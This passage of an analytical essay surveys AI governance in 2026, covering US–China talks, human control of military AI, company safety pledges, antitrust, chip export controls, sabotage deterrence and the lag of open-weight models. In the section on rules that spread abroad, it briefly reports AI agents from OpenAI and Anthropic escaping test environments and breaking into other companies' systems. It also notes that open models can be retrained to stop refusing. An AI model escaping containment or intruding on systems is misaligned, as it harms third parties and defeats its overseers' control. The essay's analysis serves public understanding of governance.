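There is no public sign that it met, though that depends partly on what counts as a meeting. On 24 September, before the leaders met, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had already held a first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to Wallstreetcn's report of the same briefing. That earlier dialogue explains why both lists refer to the "next" exchange.

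That first conversation seems to have been brief. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators in its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. They said that time had been very short and that the specifics would have to wait for November. The post suggests that at that meeting the two sides first agree on which risks are major and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. An agreement on those points would commit both sides to reporting incidents.

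On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet, and the spokeswoman referred the question to the department in charge (Wallstreetcn's note on the press conference). EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November. A week later the Chinese magazine Caixin, in a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described them as planned for that month. By early December neither government had announced a meeting. Officials may have met privately, or they may count as a meeting the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue.

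A delay of a few weeks would not matter much by itself. But the Board of Trade, which the same two governments set up in 2026, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced this within a week. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen says that farm trade is easier to make progress on than AI or chips, and that early results there could build trust. He may be right, but the difference in timing also suggests that the AI dialogue was a lower priority.

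### Military decisions

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that the rule would hold however hard the two countries competed (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If both governments mean it, this is their most substantial agreement on AI in 2026.

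The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions or present the remark as an agreement between the leaders. The two leaders also signed a declaration with President Putin that day, but Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) does not list AI among the declaration's subjects.

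In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower but firmer agreement in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their official accounts. The Shenzhen understanding would extend the principle of human control to conventional war, where armies have much more use for AI.

Bessent also described its scope in two ways, first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions". The second phrase would leave out a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish. The word "involved" is also loose, because it covers an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observes that neither side has explained how the rule will work. For now it is a norm that only one of the two governments has stated in full.

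### The United Nations and New Delhi

A UN General Assembly resolution created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on what AI can do and what risks it brings. The report must be relevant to policy but cannot recommend any particular policy. The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments together to discuss such findings. The resolution scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules, and both cover only non-military uses of AI.

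In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. A panel like this could still help rivals. In the game between Ash and Birch, a race starts if even one side is confident that the danger is low, so a shared estimate of the danger would help prevent one. But a government that rejects the panel is unlikely to revise its estimate because of the panel's report.

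The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, also in February 2026, was the fourth in a series of meetings that began in Britain in 2023. Its declaration won the support of 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the previous summit's declaration in Paris. The New Delhi declaration probably won more support because it required less of its supporters. It mostly concerns wider access to AI and its economic benefits. The shared projects it sets up, such as a collection of tools for making AI systems trustworthy, are voluntary.

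AI companies made promises in New Delhi too. They said they would publish aggregated data on how people use AI, to help researchers study its effects on jobs, and would improve the testing of their models in more languages. Both promises are useful, but neither limits what a company builds.

### What companies have promised one another

At the New Delhi summit, the Indian prime minister had the executives on stage join hands and raise them for a photograph. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, standing next to each other, each raised a fist instead.

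Rival AI companies have sometimes cooperated on safety. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models.

The strongest joint promise dates from the Seoul summit of May 2024. Sixteen companies, including American firms and China's Zhipu AI, said they would define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has reached that threshold, so a rival can't tell whether the promise is being kept.

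Anthropic went further on its own in 2023, when it adopted a policy of pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that stopping Anthropic's training while its competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

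Kaplan's reasoning fits the game theory, in which a laboratory that holds back alone usually ends up worst off. A promise to stop regardless of what others do is therefore hard to believe. But Anthropic's reversal also gives companies less reason to trust each other to hold back. In a stag hunt, each company holds back only if it is confident enough that the others will, and they have now seen the company best known for its caution give up its promise under pressure. A company could avoid both problems with a conditional promise to stop if named rivals stop and an outsider confirms it. No leading company has made a binding promise of this kind.

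On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

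A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each word (or piece of a word) before seeing it. If the *N* words that really came next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, meaning it is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A better model might reach 8. Laboratories could agree not to go below 8 without showing certain safeguards. This limit has an advantage over a limit on compute, which gets weaker as algorithms improve. Because perplexity measures the model itself, an algorithm that lowers it would bring the model closer to the limit.

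Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This is a serious problem because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and sometimes makes them worse. A company could therefore stay well within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

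The exchange is still encouraging in one way, because two fierce competitors argued in public about how to measure a shared limit, and one of them handed over data. But they have only a proposal and a reply, and have not agreed on a measure, a first limit, or an inspector. An inspector would need access to unreleased models, and the measure can't detect a model that a company has hidden.

### Competition law

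If the companies agreed to slow down, they might be breaking the law. The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a case can recover three times their losses. An agreement to delay better products can look to a court much like an agreement to raise prices, since customers get less for their money either way.

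Good intentions are a weak defence under US competition law. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument, because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. One reason for this strictness is that it can be hard to tell from outside whether companies that agree to slow down are protecting the public or just saving themselves money. In 1969, for example, the US government accused the big carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting guilt.

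Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety without this risk, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

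The subscribers have a difficult case. Courts generally require evidence of an actual agreement, not just similar statements or conduct by rivals. The companies also kept releasing more capable models. But the theory behind the suit has some basis. In 2006 American regulators acted against Valassis, a company that printed newspaper inserts, because its chief executive had used a public call with investors to tell a rival what Valassis would charge if the rival cooperated. Executives have made statements of a similar form about AI, saying roughly that they would slow down if their rivals did.

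The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the problem and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance worked for a similar problem in 2014, when companies worried about sharing information on cyberattacks and the American competition authorities said publicly that properly designed sharing was unlikely to break the law. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, and they are allowed to lobby together for a law that would bind them all.

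Competition law is a real obstacle to companies agreeing among themselves to limit AI capabilities, but a much smaller one to comparing safety tests or sharing incident reports. It would hardly matter if governments set the limits, because a company that obeys a legal limit isn't conspiring with its competitors. Competition law therefore can't explain why the United States and China have agreed on so little.

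### Hotlines and treaties

| Kind | Between states | Between companies |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | US–China dialogue and incident channel; UN panel and Global Dialogue | OpenAI's proposal for capability limits and Anthropic's reply |
| Norm | Humans involved in military decisions (by the American account); New Delhi declaration | General statements in favour of caution |
| Commitment | None specific enough to break | Seoul thresholds, set by each company; sharing of information on threats |
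| Verified limit | None | None |

The incident channel would move down to the third row if the governments agreed on what they must report and how soon. The bottom row is empty for both.

Nuclear diplomacy also began with talk. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, and in August they signed the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1971 each promised to tell the other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and in 1972 they agreed on the first limits on their missiles. By that precedent, the AI channel is an ordinary first step. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) similarly valued the September summit for setting up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

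The comparison doesn't show that the hotline led to the treaties. Negotiations over a test ban had begun in 1958, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 probably helped to produce both the hotline and the treaties. Limits on missiles also came nine years after the hotline. At that pace, limits on AI would arrive in 2035, six years after the date Plan A gives for its imagined deal.

Talk can also take the place of action. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but never held a second round. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined to take a call over the existing telephone link between the two countries' defence ministries. A dialogue lets both governments tell worried voters that they are dealing with the danger while they go on competing. In the interview where he praised the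 understanding on military AI, Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Even so, an incident channel could do more than its vague wording suggests. Each government decides how fast to develop AI based on its own estimate of the danger, and reports of real accidents in the other country's laboratories would be better evidence than speeches. But an accident also reveals what a laboratory's models can do, so each side has a reason to keep its worst accidents secret. The 1971 agreement dealt with this problem partly by naming the events that each side had to report. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they could publish a similar list for AI without either country slowing down.

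## What can govern a technology when rivals reach no agreement?

A government that has no agreement with its rivals can still take unilateral measures, such as regulating its own companies, refusing to sell a rival something it needs, or preparing its people to withstand the harm. How much these measures help depends on how the technology does harm. Nick Bostrom sorts the ways it can do so into a few kinds in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

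### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Nick Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example of humanity's luck, because the material for a bomb is hard to produce. He imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The secret would leak, no government could confiscate all the world's glass, and a few people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

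Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and states also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom considers the hypothesis unproven but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

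A black ball could do its damage in four ways:

- It could let small groups cause mass destruction, as in the example of the glass and metal.
- It could reward powerful states for causing it, for instance if whoever struck first could safely destroy the other side's missiles.
- It could reward millions of people for small harms that add up to a disaster, like a much worse version of global warming.
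- It could hide a danger that even cooperating experts overlooked. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one of the ingredients.

An AI race belongs mostly with the dangers in which powerful states stand to gain from acting dangerously. Bostrom imagines Manhattan Project scientists calculating a 1% chance that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needing ten more years to be sure. They might have tested it anyway, for fear that Germany would build one first.

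### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much more effective policing, and effective global governance. He expects little from the first two as general solutions. Ending all invention would be a catastrophe in itself, though giving up particular technologies can make sense.

Changing people's motives would do little to prevent devastation by small groups. Suppose the number of attackers needed to cause devastation is between one and a million, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers is a change of only 0.3 of a step, so it lowers the chance of devastation by about 5 percentage points. Bostrom gives a range of 5–10% for this reduction.

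That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates what the policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that at about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

He lists the main objections himself. Such a system could protect a dictator from rebellion or let a majority crush unpopular ways of living, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never lose power. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, but he warns against waiting for a black ball to appear before building the system, because a recipe for mass destruction could spread within hours. A government could build the system and leave it mostly switched off, though a later government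 could switch it on.

This offers little to rivals who can't agree. States that have failed to agree on what counts as an AI incident are unlikely to accept a world government. Surveillance at home also does little about a race between states, and Bostrom thinks it could make one worse. He doesn't expect much from one careful actor either, because its caution could help with a hidden danger only until less careful actors get the same technology. His argument is persuasive for black balls, but most harm from technology falls well short of devastation, and ordinary law has a better record with such harm.

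### Rules that spread abroad

A law can affect people far outside the country that makes it. When the European Union required phones to use a common charging socket, Apple changed the iPhone's socket worldwide instead of making a special European model. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It works when a market is too big for companies to leave and making separate versions is expensive.

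Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Few companies would train a separate model for Europe, so rules on how to train or test models may well spread beyond it. Rules on what a product may do are less likely to spread, because a company can switch off a feature in Europe or release it there later.

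The Act may also fail to cover what happens before a model reaches the market. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other companies' systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, observes that states outside the EU have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation abroad. There are exceptions, notably China, which has required companies to register many public AI services since 2023. Chesterman also worries that companies now have most of the expertise. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked in 2022.

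### Liability and insurance

Liability law makes a company pay for the harm it causes. It suits harm that builds up from many small acts, because courts can respond once the damage appears, even if nobody predicted it.

Liability works badly for harm larger than the company can pay for. Suppose a shortcut saves a company $600 million but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would be better off without the shortcut. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500 million and it gains by taking the shortcut.

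Compulsory insurance would fix this only if insurers could cover the whole loss. Private insurers would not do so for nuclear power, and in 1957 the US Congress capped what the industry would owe after an accident. Insurers do better with common losses, such as those from chatbots giving bad medical advice, because they can use past claims to set a price, which they can't do for a first catastrophe. Neither liability nor insurance has much effect on a foreign developer with no business in the country.

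### Testing models before release

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

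The government of the leading country therefore held back its own companies during a race, if only for 19 days. This counts against the claim that competition always defeats regulators. It's harder to say whether the delay made anyone safer, because the administration has refused to release information about the framework. Early access is most useful for finding hidden dangers before millions of people use a model, but it comes too late to prevent problems inside the laboratory.

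### Controlling the supply of chips

American companies design the best AI chips, so the United States can slow China's AI development by banning sales of the most advanced ones to China. Chinese companies have partly avoided the ban by renting chips in other countries. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented compute at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

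A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides a lot of compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. At 40% of full speed, that many H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, in a little over five weeks.

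Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

China has much less compute of its own. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much total compute as Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. They blame export controls for much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, which has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

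The effect on Chinese models is less clear. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relying on unnamed sources, reports that Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI) missed its November date for a new flagship model. Its rival Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. But the new rule was only a week old, so it can't explain much of Z.AI's delay. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

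The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* may be too gloomy about the Chinese companies, because a shortage of chips also gives them a reason to use compute more efficiently. On 23 November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters, which the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

Chip controls also change with the politics of one country. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China the H200, a chip more powerful than the H100. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that in May the bureau stressed that Chinese companies' sites abroad still needed licences. In November a new rule restricted China's remote use of rented chips in overseas data centres. The origin of that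 rule is in doubt. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

Chip controls may do more harm in the long run because they give China a strong reason to build a complete chip industry of its own. If it succeeds, the United States will no longer control the supply, and inspectors under any future agreement will have more factories to monitor. The controls also support the Chinese suspicion that American safety proposals are meant to keep China behind.

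### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can restrain each other without an agreement. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage its projects, first with spies and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

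Sabotage would change the game between Ash and Birch, in which a laboratory that races alone gets 5 and two that hold back get 3 each. If Birch could cut Ash's payoff to 1 with probability q, racing alone would be worth 5 − 4q to Ash. Ash would hold back if q were above 1/2, so sabotage would have to be fairly reliable to deter it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, doubt that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects would work like nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. A government would have to sabotage a rival's AI before that AI became dangerous, when the government may not know how advanced it is. A state that expects sabotage will also hide and protect its projects.

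Military strikes against nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret weapons programme. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Neither country could threaten Israel with nuclear retaliation, whereas China and the United States could threaten each other with it.

### Demonstrating restraint

A government might also try to make its rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what the United States could do if other states thought AI was about to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting power to get its way in everything. Those states might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean that the United States would keep developing AI but show that it would not use the technology to threaten other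 countries' survival.

Such a promise is believable only if the state would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Suppose an aggressive United States would gain 100 by dominating its rivals. If it would lose 120 in reputation or forfeited property for doing so, it would keep its promise. If it had instead spent the 120 in advance to prove its good intentions, that money would be gone either way, and it would still gain 100 by dominating. Patell and Guest conclude that costs a state pays regardless of its later behaviour, whether at once or in instalments, prove very little, because an aggressive state would also pay them to avoid being attacked while it waited.

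They see more promise in costs that a state can recover by keeping its promise. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise, much as in Plan A's scheme for Mongolia and Canada.

Two problems weaken every such signal. AI might make the United States so rich and powerful that a penalty that looks huge today would seem trivial. New leaders could also take over, or power could change the current ones.

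The surest method would be to make domination impossible, perhaps by building AI that refuses to help with it. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival could not easily check whether a developer had a secret model without the restriction. Rivals might build some weapons to fire only in response to an attack, though each side would then look for ways to deceive the sensors.

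Patell and Guest also suggest steps that need no new technology, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Congress could take more control over decisions to use force, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill might not have covered a quick strike by AI weapons, because it defined a significant armed conflict as one that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

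None of this would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain such an advantage and abuse it. Patell and Guest reply that real governments will be much less certain, so even modest reassurance might prevent a war. That seems right, but reassurance would not necessarily slow the race, because a rival that no longer feared for its survival could still want to win.

### How governments could lose the option

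Governments that see no need to restrain AI now may want to later. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what could make that impossible. Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize. His analysis assumes an arrangement like MIRI's draft, with a limit on training and inspectors watching the chips. It describes four groups of developments that could defeat such an arrangement:

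| Group | Development | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | AI chips, or the factories that make them, spread too widely to track | With difficulty |
| | Developers learn to fool the monitoring | Yes |
| Training limits | Developers train across many small sites, or limits on research fail | With difficulty |
| | Better algorithms or new methods need far less compute | Almost impossible |
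| Dangerous models | Somebody trains or releases one, or one spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or world politics becomes less favourable | With difficulty |
| | Companies block restraint, states refuse inspections, or nobody enforces the rules | Yes |

Better algorithms could weaken a limit on training compute by reducing the compute needed to train a given model. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement a year, but Barnett cites estimates of up to 60-fold. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in about four years at the threefold rate and in about 13 months at 60-fold.

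A dangerous model would be the hardest thing to undo. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training leaves copies on many machines. Even an honest government could not prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, develop monitoring equipment, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and talk to China. One country could start most of this alone at a modest cost. He argues for starting early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. His proposal is close to Collingridge's advice to keep a technology changeable, and it requires much less of governments than a pause does.

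The proposals have their own risks. To make chips easier to track, Barnett would restrict small buyers' purchases and have them rent compute from a few large companies instead. This would strengthen some of the companies whose political influence he lists as a threat.

### Defences and resilience

A government can benefit from better defences whatever its rivals do. Bostrom argues that steering technological development is worthwhile even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, because a defence that comes before the weapon can save lives. He would speed up the detection of disease outbreaks and avoid work on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb factories smaller and easier to hide. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than let everybody buy a machine to make it at home.

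Some defences even help the rival. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. It did not need Soviet agreement to do this, and the locks made both countries safer from an unauthorised launch.

Resilience means being able to absorb harm and recover from it. In 2017 a cyberattack aimed at Ukraine spread around the world and disabled the computers of Maersk, the Danish shipping company. Maersk recovered within weeks partly because a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana, which held the only surviving copy of data it needed to rebuild its network. A planned offline backup would have preserved that data without relying on luck, and it would work equally well against an attack by an AI agent.

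Neither approach is enough if attack stays much easier than defence. Bostrom suspects that no technology will ever fully protect against nuclear weapons, and the same may be true of mirror bacteria.

### Downloadable models

The time available to prepare for a new AI capability depends partly on how soon anyone can download a model that has it. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag for cybersecurity. Downloadable models are even further behind the models that companies have not yet released.

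Suppose a closed model becomes good enough in January to find serious flaws in hospital software. Its developer can refuse suspicious requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it. By Epoch's estimate, a downloadable model could do the same work by August, and anyone could run it privately and train it to stop refusing. Hospitals would have about seven months to find and repair the flaws, but only if they started in January.

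Better safeguards against distillation and tighter chip controls might lengthen the lag between American and Chinese models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible gap of up to nine months in its headline. A longer lag would give defenders more time, but the models would still arrive. American tests and lawsuits can delay an American model, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a similar one, and nobody can recall the copies once it is published.

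Unilateral measures cannot stop a rival from moving ahead. If the United States paused alone, China would probably catch up within months or a few years, depending on how much it had relied on American ideas and chips. Chip controls could slow China down, and sabotage might slow it further, at the risk of war.

The Chinese government could do more than the American one about downloadable models, because Chinese companies make the best ones. It could tell those companies to keep their most capable models private. It might do so even without an agreement, since a model that can be used to hack American hospitals can also be used to hack Chinese ones.

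## Do the warnings overstate the danger?

People who call the warnings about AI overblown may mean that the technology is moving more slowly than the warnings suggest, that it will do less harm, or that institutions will cope better. Someone can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, a sceptic who expected AI to stop improving in 2024 was wrong about its pace but may still be right that it won't cause a catastrophe.

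### Harari's critics

The historian Niall Ferguson thinks Harari is an alarmist. In *The Doom Nexus*, Ferguson (2025) calls him "a historian turned prophet of the End Times" and his scholarship shallow. He also complains that the threat Harari warns of keeps changing. *Sapiens* ended with a damaged climate, *Homo Deus* (2017) warned that information technology might reduce people "from engineers to chips, then to data", and *Nexus* warns about AI.

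Harari's move from one danger to another does not mean that an earlier forecast failed. The passages Ferguson quotes from him describe what could or might happen and give no dates, so nothing has refuted them. For the same reason, Harari has earned little credit as a forecaster.

In *Nexus*, Yuval Noah Harari blames the fall of the Roman Republic on inadequate information networks. In *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a reviewer for the American libertarian magazine *Reason* objects that he leaves out failed land reform and political brinkmanship, and that Julius Caesar rose partly because the networks worked well. During nine years of war in Gaul, Caesar stayed famous at home by sending back his *Commentaries*, which people probably recited to large audiences.

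Harari could answer that it is much easier to get one general's reports to Rome than to let millions of people across an empire debate and vote. The reviewer grants that this weaker claim may be true. Still, the omission of land reform is serious and a good reason to check Harari's history before relying on it. It weakens his case about AI much less, because game theory explains why rivals race whether or not his account of Rome is right.

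The reviewer also accuses Harari of unfairly downplaying human agency. Harari writes in *Nexus* that AI might exploit human weaknesses "with superhuman efficiency", and he seems to give people little ability to resist. He cites the spread of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but the reviewer replies that it mostly attracted Americans already inclined to believe such things.

People may be easier to persuade than the reviewer thinks. In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues had about 2,000 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the chatbot was arguing for the truth, so the experiment didn't measure how well a chatbot could spread a lie.

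The reviewer also says that Harari picks out bad news and extrapolates it as though nobody would take countermeasures. This complaint is reasonable for forecasts of harm, since people usually respond to harm, but weaker for forecasts of AI's capabilities, where extrapolation has recently worked very well.

### AI as normal technology

In April 2024 the economist Amar Bhidé argued in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI* that AI is more like telephones or vaccines than nuclear weapons. He thinks transformative technologies develop gradually, through the work of many people with no one in charge. But that also makes their development hard to stop, which is much of what worries Harari.

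One of Bhidé's own examples, the mRNA vaccine, also shows how suddenly a slow technology can speed up. Scientists worked on mRNA for about thirty years without producing an approved vaccine. Chinese researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and people in Britain were receiving an mRNA vaccine that December.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species.

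Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the products companies build with it and from people's slow adoption of those products. Factory owners, for example, took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that used, among other clues, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases at one university hospital.

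AI may also be good at a task without being dependable. Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (described in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks will complete five in a row only 33% of the time, if its failures are independent. A company that needs all five done will hesitate to buy it.

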